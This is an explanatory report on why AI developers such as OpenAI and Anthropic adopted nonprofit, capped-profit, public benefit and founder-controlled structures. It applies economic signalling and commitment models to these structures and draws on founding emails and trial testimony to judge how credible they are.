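# Why AI developers choose unusual corporate structures, and how far those structures can be trusted

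## The legal forms AI developers have chosen

A company's legal form determines who controls it, who receives its profits and what its directors owe to other people. Most American technology companies are ordinary for-profit corporations, but some leading AI developers have chosen other structures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic gives a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board. Both companies have presented these arrangements as a way to keep profit from overriding the public's interest in safe AI. No law required the arrangements, so they are a kind of self-regulation.

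### How an ordinary company is run

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and startups typically incorporate in Delaware. The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, attributes this to tax, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs. In a Delaware corporation, the shareholders elect the board of directors, normally with one vote per share. The board appoints and dismisses senior managers and approves large decisions such as a sale of the company. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which require them to take proper care over decisions and put the interests of both ahead of their own. Any profit the company distributes goes to the shareholders.

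A young company has a small group of shareholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which are funds that buy stakes in risky young companies, insist on board seats when they invest and together often end up with most of the votes. It cites the startup NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% and the founder 3%. According to Weiss, founders control the board at first. Over successive rounds of investment, they come to share it equally with investors, often with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept, and may later be in the minority.

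In an ordinary company, the people with power are the people who stand to profit. Such a company can still be cautious about safety, though its legal form does not require it. Weiss points out that directors have broad discretion to spend money on safety as long as they can plausibly justify the spending as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them.

A different legal form can change who makes decisions, who gets the money, and what duties the directors owe. Weiss sorts the innovations of OpenAI and Anthropic into similar categories. The distinctions matter because a change in one area often leaves the other two as they were.

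### Five departures from the ordinary form

A nonprofit may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it. It has no shareholders, so nobody elects its directors on behalf of investors. At OpenAI, according to press reports that Weiss cites, bylaws from 2016 let the directors appoint and remove one another. A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission. Because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, it struggles to raise capital. OpenAI's early supporters committed $1 billion in donations, but by 2019 the company expected to need billions for computing power and staff, so it sought investors.

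OpenAI used a capped-profit structure from 2019 to 2025 to take investors' money while keeping its nonprofit in charge. OpenAI (2019) announced a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees became limited partners, who have a claim on returns but do not run the business. The nonprofit became the general partner, which runs it. Each limited partner's return was capped at a set multiple of the original stake, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake had earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

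The cap dealt only with money, and OpenAI combined it with rules about control and duties. The partnership's first obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including on decisions about payouts. In March 2019 the board consisted of three employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five people from outside the company.

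It is hard to judge how far the cap restrained anyone. First-round investors gained from each extra dollar of profit, as ordinary shareholders would, until their investment had grown a hundredfold. Later caps were lower, but it is unclear by how much. Weiss repeats a rumour that Microsoft's 2019 investment was capped at 20 times, and according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the figure was by then in single digits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, described the size of the cap as not transparent. OpenAI had also left itself room to change the design, writing in its 2019 announcement, "We may update our implementation as the world changes."

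A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates it. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Unless the company adds other provisions, shareholders still elect the board and receive the profits. Nevada and some other states have a near-equivalent called a benefit corporation.

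Anthropic also added a trust that elects directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In most trusts, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, but Delaware also permits a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated purpose instead. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of the company's shares, worth almost nothing as an investment, that carries the right to elect one of five directors at the start and eventually a majority. The trustees are disinterested overseers, people who hold power over a company to protect its public purpose and have no financial stake in it. The trust changes who chooses the directors but leaves the shareholders' claim on profits intact. The directors' duties come from Anthropic's PBC form.

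Founder control also gives insiders more say over decisions. The usual method is to issue two classes of shares with unequal votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the rest carry one. The founder casts 100 votes and everybody else casts 90. In February, when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX was considering such shares, Fortune (2026) noted that founders tend to pitch them as a way to keep to a long-term plan, while critics say they make founders less accountable. Both can be true, because founder control shields a company from impatient investors and also lets the founders pursue whatever plans they have, cautious or reckless.

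Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, as did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the preceding 45 years.

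### Who uses what in December 2026

OpenAI finished a restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, which is now a PBC called OpenAI Group. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. All shareholders own the same ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. That description rules out a profit cap, although Weiss treats the end of the caps as only one possible reading of OpenAI's announcement. The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (December 4, 2026). OpenAI has not yet gone public, but *OpenAI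 signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that it submitted a confidential filing in June without settling on a date.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its structure combines three of the five departures. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed in October, describes a PBC in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A single founders' share, which has no claim on profits, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In most founder-controlled companies, founders lose control if they sell or give away enough stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders could give away 98% of theirs and keep their say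 over the controlling vote, Lichtenberg notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the trust, so the table's entry for who elects the board does not show who has final control.

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). A new class of nonvoting shares will let Meta pay for acquisitions and AI researchers without diluting his control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, also has shares with unequal votes. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index lists Meta and Google DeepMind as for-profit companies, along with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer in the table.

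xAI, Musk's AI company, has changed its legal form most often. It started in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit, became a benefit corporation the next month and gave up that status in May 2024, according to the same index. It now belongs to SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation according to its *S-1/A* (2026) and went public in June 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes according to its May filing, as reported by investingLive (2026). In late November, *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) put the figure at 84% and described merger talks with Tesla, which could change it again. Fortune (2026) reported in May that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk from the top posts, and that he controls those votes, so he would have to vote for his own dismissal.

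The legal form of Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, is uncertain. The company says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. Weiss thinks this may hint at an unusual structure, but a statement about a business model is not evidence of a legal form.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Who gets the profits | Directors' duties |
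|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, including the Foundation | Balance profit, people affected and public benefit |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust and founder control | Trust elects the majority; founders' share dominates the vote for the rest | Shareholders | Balance profit, people affected and public benefit |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, with unequal votes | Alphabet's shareholders | Ordinary |
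| Meta | For-profit with founder control | Zuckerberg, with 61% of votes | Shareholders | Ordinary |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit with founder control | Musk, with about 84% of votes | SpaceX's shareholders | Ordinary |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | For-profit (China) | Its owners | Its owners | Ordinary |

The developers in the table differ least in how they treat profits. The boldest part of OpenAI's 2019 design was a limit on what investors could earn, but no developer in the table is known to have such a limit today. OpenAI and Anthropic remain unusual in their arrangements for control and duties. OpenAI's Foundation is one of the company's largest shareholders and grows richer as the company does, whereas Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits.

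### Signals and commitments

People who praise or criticise these forms often confuse two functions a form might have, signalling and commitment. A signal is an observable act that lets outsiders learn what someone is like, because a different kind of person would have had to give up too much to do it. A commitment is an act that changes what someone will later be able or willing to do.

Suppose a roofer who is new in town has a certificate that took four years of evening classes to earn. A careless roofer would probably have given up, so the certificate is a signal to customers, but it does nothing to prevent shoddy work in the future. If the roofer then signs a contract to repair any leak free of charge for ten years, a bad roof will cost the roofer money. The contract is a commitment because it changes how the roofer does the next job. It may also be a signal, since a roofer who expected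 leaks would hesitate to sign it. But if the roofer can cancel the contract at a month's notice, it is weak both as a signal and as a commitment.

Founders give up power when they hand control of a board to outsiders, and doing so may put off investors, so it could signal their intentions. It is a commitment only to the extent that founders and investors cannot take control back. xAI's benefit status lasted thirteen months, so whatever Musk intended by it, it cannot have bound the company very tightly.

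Three questions about these forms need evidence. The first is why developers adopted them, whether out of conviction, to win over staff and donors, to keep regulators away, or for a mixture of reasons that even the founders might not be able to separate. The second is whether outsiders, such as regulators or prospective employees, can learn from the form how a developer is likely to behave. The third is whether the forms last when a great deal of money depends on changing them, or end in conversion, the exchange of one legal form for another that is usually less binding.

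## Economic theory: when a legal form tells outsiders something

A founder who cares about safety and one who only wants to look careful can file the same incorporation papers. Outsiders cannot see their motives, so they learn something from the papers only if the two founders have different incentives to file them. Economists have studied such problems since the 1970s, mostly using examples of schools, hospitals and charities, but their models give fairly precise conditions that anyone can apply to an AI developer.

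### The signalling condition

An unusual legal form brings a founder some benefit from other people's trust, which may be better recruits or easier fundraising, but the founder gives up profit or power. The form separates sincere founders from insincere ones only if the benefit outweighs the sacrifice for sincere founders but not for insincere ones. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces this reasoning to a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence, in which employers can infer a worker's ability from education even though education does nothing to raise it.

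Suppose the benefit of adopting the form is 10, and the cost is 4 for a sincere founder and 12 for an insincere one. The sincere founder gains 6 overall and adopts the form, while the insincere founder would lose 2 and does not. The cost is higher for the insincere founder because the form forbids things that founder wants to do, such as paying out all the profits, which the sincere founder had little interest in doing anyway.

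Suppose the insincere founder has a probability p of escaping the form later at no cost, after enjoying the trust it brought. The expected cost of adopting the form falls to 12 × (1 − p). With a 10% chance of escape, it is 10.8, still more than the benefit of 10. With a 25% chance, it is 9, so the insincere founder adopts the form too. The signal fails once p exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If founders think they have a one-in-four chance of getting out of a form, outsiders therefore learn nothing from its adoption, even if it looks very restrictive on paper.

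In practice founders differ, so a legal form may deter some insincere ones but not all. Imagine 100 founders, half of them sincere. If all 50 sincere founders and 20 of the insincere ones adopt the form, the chance that a founder who adopted it is sincere is 50 in 70, or 71%, up from 50%. That helps outsiders judge sincerity, though a regulator deciding whether to relax a safety rule might want better odds. If all the insincere founders adopt the form too, the chance stays at 50%.

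Outsiders rarely know the numbers in this calculation. They are the people who most need to estimate p, but the founders and their lawyers have a much better idea of how easily they could amend the documents.

### Why a selfish founder might give up profits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the leading economic explanation of nonprofits in 1980. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, summarise it as a theory of "contract failure". In some industries customers cannot easily judge a service or bargain over it. A patient in an emergency, for example, has no time to compare hospitals. The nonprofit form reassures the patient that the hospital's main aim is not to earn money for shareholders.

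Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*. In the basic version, they ask whether a founder who cares only about money, comfort and effort would ever choose nonprofit status.

The founder first picks a legal form and then sells a service at an agreed price. After the sale, the founder can put effort E into cutting costs in ways that no court could verify. A school might hire weaker teachers, or a nursing home might sedate its residents because sedatives are cheaper than staff. The effort saves K(E), and each extra unit of effort saves less than the one before. It also lowers quality by mE, where m measures how much each unit of effort hurts the customer. Customers expect this and offer mE less for the service.

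The founder of a for-profit company keeps every dollar saved. If a unit of effort is as unpleasant as losing a dollar, the founder keeps cutting costs until the saving from one more unit of effort, K'(E), falls to one dollar. The founder of a nonprofit cannot take the money home but can spend it on perquisites, such as better offices and longer holidays. These are worth only d per dollar to the founder, with d below 1, so the founder stops cutting sooner, when dK'(E) = 1.

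Suppose K(E) = 2√E, so that K'(E) = 1/√E, and a dollar of perquisites is worth 80 cents to the founder. The for-profit founder chooses an effort of 1. The nonprofit founder chooses 0.64, which is 36% less effort on cutting costs.

Customers will pay more for a service whose founder has less reason to degrade it. Nonprofit status is worthwhile if that higher price outweighs the loss from taking profits as perquisites. Write F for the for-profit founder's effort, N for the nonprofit founder's, and B for the surplus before any cost-cutting, meaning what customers would pay for the undamaged service minus the cost of providing it. A selfish founder chooses nonprofit status when

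d[B − mN + K(N)] − N > B − mF + K(F) − F.

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.8B − 0.512m + 0.64 > B − m + 1, so m must exceed (0.2B + 0.36)/0.488. This threshold is about 1.97 when B is 3 and about 13.0 when B is 30. The table shows both cases for a service where m is 3.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort put into cost-cutting | 1 | 0.64 |
| Costs saved | 2 | 1.6 |
| Quality lost | 3 | 1.92 |
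| Founder's payoff if B is 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Founder's payoff if B is 30 | 28 | 23.10 |

Nonprofit status raises the price customers will pay by 1.08 in both cases, which is the difference in lost quality. In the less profitable business, that is enough to make a selfish founder better off as a nonprofit. In the more profitable one, the founder would lose about 6 by taking the surplus as perquisites, far more than the 1.08 increase in price. Rising profitability therefore makes nonprofit status unattractive to the founder, even though customers need its protection as much as before.

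Glaeser and Shleifer argue that nonprofit status works as a commitment only if the founder cannot collect the revenue, then convert the organisation into a for-profit and keep the money. They thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricted the use of profits after a conversion.

A small extension of their model adds the possibility of conversion. If the founder thinks there is a 50% chance of converting and keeping the profits, a dollar saved is worth 90 cents on average, halfway between 80 cents and a full dollar. Effort then rises from 0.64 to 0.81. The prospect of conversion thus removes about half of the restraint, possibly years before anyone proposes converting. AI founders and investors have some reason to expect such changes, since OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure in 2025.

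Every founder in the basic model is selfish, so nonprofit status is purely a commitment, and outsiders learn nothing from it about a founder's character. Glaeser and Shleifer then add founders who care about quality for its own sake, to a degree a. These founders stop cutting earlier, when K'(E) = 1 + am in a for-profit or dK'(E) = 1 + am in a nonprofit. Under a technical assumption about K, founders who care more are more likely to choose nonprofit status. The choice can therefore signal how much a founder cares when outsiders cannot observe this directly.

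The same equations show why outsiders should be careful about inferring a founder's character from legal form. If a is 0.5 and m is 2, a caring founder of an ordinary company chooses an effort of 0.25, while a selfish founder of a nonprofit chooses 0.64. In this example customers are much safer with the for-profit, and the founder's motives matter more than the form. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that a person with a strong enough reputation may not need the nonprofit form. They suggest that Mother Teresa could have convinced everyone of her commitment to the poor while running a for-profit.

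### Who pays for trust in an AI developer

The customers in this economic model pay for protection because they are the ones who would get hurt. That is partly true in AI, since a business that gives an AI model access to its files has good reason to care whether the developer skimped on security. But many of the people at risk are not customers. Someone whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and so would have no payment to withhold.

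In the model, if customers bear only a tenth of the harm from cost-cutting, the price they offer falls by only a tenth as much. The total harm then has to be ten times greater before a selfish founder would choose nonprofit status, so the threshold rises from about 2 to about 20 when B is 3, and from 13 to 130 when B is 30. If customers bear none of the harm, the founder would not choose nonprofit status however great the danger to the public. Any reward for restraint would have to come from somebody else, plausibly staff, donors, safety-minded customers or regulators.

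Staff are probably the best candidate. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that employees may prefer a nonprofit because it gains less from holding down their pay once they have committed to it. That argument is weak for AI researchers, who can usually find another job. Glaeser and Shleifer use Silicon Valley as an example of a place where competition between employers protects workers well enough. A developer could still attract researchers who would accept less money to work on a mission they care about. However, staff at these companies often own shares, so they also gain when the company puts profit first.

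Donors usually have no clear contract and cannot take their money back, and Glaeser and Shleifer think the need for donations is probably the most important reason to choose nonprofit status. They also predict that donations shrink as an organisation finds other income. OpenAI's move from donors to investors roughly fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence for their model because a much simpler explanation, that donors could not supply enough money, fits the same sequence. Nonprofits can also come under pressure to convert when money is tight, not only when profits are high. Glaeser and Shleifer mention nonprofit hospitals that converted when their revenues came under pressure, which they explain by the shrinking surplus available to spend on doctors.

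Customers might pay more for products from a developer they regard as careful. They would mostly be paying for qualities they notice, such as reliability and privacy, and a developer could do very well on these while neglecting rarer and larger dangers.

Regulators act for the public, so they come closest to the missing buyer. They could reward a legal form with lighter supervision. Both sides may gain if the form restrains the developer, but otherwise the public gives up some protection and gets nothing in return.

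The model is also hard to apply to AI because most of the structures now in use do not weaken the profit motive in the way it describes. A pure nonprofit does, and so does a profit cap once returns reach it. The other forms can restrain a company only by changing who makes decisions or what duties those people have. Glaeser and Shleifer come closest to discussing these other forms when they remark that a nonprofit's commitment is stronger if its board consists of people who have no use for perquisites, which is also part of the case for disinterested overseers.

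Even a pure nonprofit structure may have little effect on some AI founders. The model assumes that founders value perquisites much less than cash, but a founder who mainly wants to build more powerful AI might value a dollar of extra computing power almost as much as a dollar of income. If the founder values it at 95 cents, effort is 0.90, close to the for-profit level of 1. Nonprofit status therefore restrains founders who want to get rich more than those who want to build the technology quickly.

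### Doubts about the nonprofit label

Hwang and Lund accept that contract failure explains some nonprofits but think it leaves out too many others. Nonprofit foundations or trusts control the brewer Carlsberg, the chocolate maker Hershey and the furniture company IKEA, and customers have no trouble judging the quality of beer, chocolate or furniture. Even in Hansmann's example of colleges, published rankings now give parents much of the information they once lacked.

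Hwang and Lund propose instead that a clear purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere, by giving managers a direction, motivating employees and giving people connected with the company a standard to hold it to. They open with Anthropic as an example of a business controlled by a charitable trust, a description they published before the company's 2026 filing set out the founders' voting power. If their theory is right, a purpose-driven structure can be good for business, which helps explain why developers adopt one but also makes it weaker evidence of sacrifice. In terms of the signalling condition, an insincere founder who expects the same gains in recruitment and morale faces a lower net cost.

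*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects Hansmann's theory more completely. It argues that managers want leisure as well as income. Poor service takes less effort and costs less to provide, so managers of both nonprofits and for-profits will provide it when customers cannot tell. Glaeser and Shleifer reach the opposite conclusion because in their model cutting costs is hard work, and a nonprofit founder has less reason to do it.

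The assumption that fits AI depends on the shortcut. Skipping a safety test saves both money and effort, so a nonprofit's managers would be tempted too. Redesigning a product to run more cheaply with weaker safeguards takes a lot of work, so the nonprofit form could discourage it.

The article also argues that nonprofit status may cost untrustworthy providers less than trustworthy ones, if the untrustworthy are also inefficient and had little profit to give up. This would reverse the signalling condition. If the form costs a sincere founder 4 and an insincere one 3, any benefit large enough to attract the sincere founder would also attract the insincere one. Profit caps could have a similar problem. A developer with little chance of earning its investors a hundredfold return gives up almost nothing by promising to stop there, while one with excellent prospects gives up a lot. Outsiders might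 then learn more from the cap about the company's prospects than about its intentions.

### Certification in place of a legal form

*The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar 2026) examines when a for-profit company can do as much good as a nonprofit. It models businesses that try to help disadvantaged people. A founder's payoff is vP + γq, where P is the firm's earnings, v is the share the founder can keep (1 in a for-profit, less in a nonprofit), q is the quality of the help, and γ is how much the founder cares about that quality.

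A bakery owner who wants to help people with no work history can pay for a training course or hire them and teach them on the job. An employer can see what each person already knows how to do and adjust the training, but someone who only pays for a course cannot. When people's abilities vary widely, an owner who cares enough about the result will help only through employment, and the help is then equally good whether the bakery is a for-profit or a nonprofit. When abilities vary little, or the owner cares less, some of the help is simple giving, which nonprofits do better. Eldar contrasts this with Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which nonprofits always have the stronger incentive to provide quality.

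For-profit founders in Eldar's model can convince donors in two ways. They can ask for only small donations, which shows that they would rather help a few people well than raise as much as possible. They can also use a certifier, who checks that the firm really does hire, lend to or buy from the people it claims to help. Checking this is easier than measuring how much good the firm does, and in the model it keeps quality high even when donors cannot observe quality. Eldar points to fair trade labels and to an American scheme that certifies lenders serving low-income communities. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of certified lenders rose by 40% and the industry's assets tripled to more than $450 billion. Certification can therefore coexist with rapid growth, though growth alone does not prove that quality held up.

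The model applies only imperfectly to AI developers. Eldar leaves out commercial nonprofits such as hospitals and universities, and the result depends on the firm dealing directly with the people it wants to help. An AI developer does not deal directly with most of the people its products could endanger. The result also assumes that the founder cares about quality, but outsiders want to find out whether AI founders do.

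The case for certifying conduct applies more easily to AI developers. An outside body could check whether a developer ran a particular safety test much more easily than it could check why the developer became a PBC. Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of diamond dealers, which are for-profit businesses whose buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit. The nonprofit form reassures buyers that the certifier has little to gain from taking a bribe, and the dealers can keep whatever legal form they like.

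### How rewards wear a signal out

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory directly to AI companies. It uses "beneficence signalling" to cover all the ways developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society, including published principles, audits and test scores. Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intentions is not a signal on its own, because a company can issue one whether or not it plans to behave well. The employees who wrote it may be honest about their intentions and still be wrong about what the company will do.

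A good signal is hard or expensive to fake. When gazelles see a predator, they jump high, which only a healthy animal can do. Poisonous frogs' bright colours are a less reliable signal, because some harmless frogs have them too and benefit from the resemblance. If a company could fake a signal, making the signal expensive can deter it from doing so, as long as companies that mean what they say can still afford it.

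Signals can also lose their meaning over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In the standard illustration, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. Dead cobras had been a fair sign that the cobra population was shrinking, but they stopped being one once they were worth money.

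The same thing could happen to legal forms. In the earlier example, the form brought a benefit of 10 and would have cost an insincere founder 12. If a regulator now exempts companies with that form from a burdensome rule, and the exemption is worth 5, the benefit rises to 15. Insincere founders then adopt the form too, so the regulator's reliance on it makes it uninformative. The benefit can also be too small, since below 4 even sincere founders would not adopt the form. By this reasoning, a developer that adopted a costly structure before anyone rewarded it gives outsiders better evidence of sincerity than one that copied the structure after it became popular with recruits or officials.

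Rosenstock favours using a variety of signals, which are harder to game than a single one. For a regulator, this would mean treating legal form as one piece of evidence alongside test results, audits and past conduct.

### Four kinds of costly signal

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals about AI into four kinds in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The scheme comes from Quek's work on how countries make threats believable. It classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET's examples are mostly policies and technical measures, but the scheme also works for legal forms.

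| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Legal fees, and investment lost because the structure puts investors off |
| Installment | Later | No | Profits above a cap, passed to a nonprofit as they arise |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays for breaking the promise | A public mission or PBC duty that invites criticism or lawsuits if the company ignores it |
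| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Founders' shares placed with a third party and returned if the company keeps its safety commitments |

The last example is hypothetical. CSET's own example of a reducible cost is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, which is expensive at first but can pay off later.

Most real structures combine several kinds of cost. A company that sets up a trust to elect directors pays lawyers at the start, gives up some control each year and risks embarrassment if it later overrides the trust. Outsiders may misjudge how much these costs matter to the company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

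Quek points out that if the sender can stop bearing installment costs, the promise needs some other penalty behind it. OpenAI's profit cap had this weakness, because the company had left itself free to change the design.

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at 10, but only the reducible kind did at 2. The study concerned imaginary countries, so it offers at most a hint about how people would judge a company's promise of restraint.

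In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same scheme to a problem closer to that of AI developers. They ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs are poor signals here, because an aggressive country gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready. It will therefore accept any fixed cost that the peaceful country would accept.

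An AI company that stands to gain a great deal could reason the same way. Suppose being left alone is worth 10 to a sincere developer and 50 to an insincere one that plans to exploit its position later. A fixed cost of 8 deters neither, and a fixed cost of 20 deters only the sincere one. For the cost to deter only the insincere developer, it must fall on the one that breaks its word, as it does with tied hands and reducible costs.

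The penalty must also be large enough to matter after the company has become much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. A country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may care little about its reputation, and fines that seem enormous today could be small if AI makes its owner vastly richer. They see more promise in escrow, in which the country would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its commitment, but they note that this has little precedent. They are more optimistic when rivals are unsure about the country's capabilities and intentions, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough. Regulators and employees are often similarly unsure about an AI developer.

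Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem: the sender of a signal may change. New people may take over, or the same people may come to want different things as more power comes within reach. A founder's sacrifice in 2015 could have been an accurate signal then but be weak evidence of how the company will behave a decade later. A legal form can handle this problem better than a personal sacrifice because it can bind successors who never shared the founder's views, provided they cannot amend it.

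## Founding records and testimony: why the developers chose their forms

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's motives comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk co-founded the company, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. By then, both sides had made years of private emails public. For Anthropic and xAI, the record consists almost entirely of public statements.

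Both kinds of evidence are slanted. Companies write announcements to persuade, and litigants choose documents that help their case. OpenAI (2024), for instance, published a timeline of emails under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines the court exhibits with the emails OpenAI released. Many of the emails went to Musk, whose donations OpenAI needed, so even in private the other founders had some reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. A motive is more credible if the founders gave it both in public and in private, and more credible still if admitting it made them look bad.

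### Protecting the mission from profit

In its founding announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that a nonprofit could aim to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". Sam Altman had been making a similar case in private since the spring. In a May 25 email to Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit".

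On June 24 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, decide how to use it when the right choice was not obvious. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. On November 20 he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

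Altman suggested these safeguards before OpenAI had a public to impress, so they are fairly good evidence that he really wanted to protect the mission. He also wanted to beat Google, and his June plan put him among the five people in charge.

Musk replied on November 20 that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Even so, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) concludes from the trial exhibits that he largely drafted OpenAI's mission and heavily influenced its early structure.

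Some of OpenAI's founders changed their minds within two years. In March 2017 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing the company's later restructuring plan. On July 13, 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a private message that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman added that he and Ilya Sutskever agreed. Altman may well have meant what he said in March, but by that summer the interview was an outdated guide to what OpenAI's leaders thought.

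Brockman also kept a journal in the company's early days. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman at the trial about an entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. People usually have less reason to pose in a journal than in an email to a donor, so the entry is good evidence that Brockman felt an obligation, though it seems to have been at least partly to Musk. The entry does not show that Brockman thought a for-profit would be dangerous for the public, or explain why OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

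### Attracting researchers

The founders openly discussed with one another using OpenAI's public image to recruit. On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that it mostly needed to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was blunter on December 8, writing that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

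In his draft from that day, Musk warned that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. The published announcement kept that hope but replaced the warning about pay with a statement that the work was difficult. Both the public and private records therefore support recruitment as a motive, though the founders described it much more frankly in private.

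The appeal seems to have worked, though pay seems to have helped too. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that Google's AI lab DeepMind was about to make recruits large counteroffers. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". By February 2016 the founding team earned salaries of $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator, according to an email from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Another researcher, who earned $800,000 at Facebook, was close to joining but worried about the pay cut.

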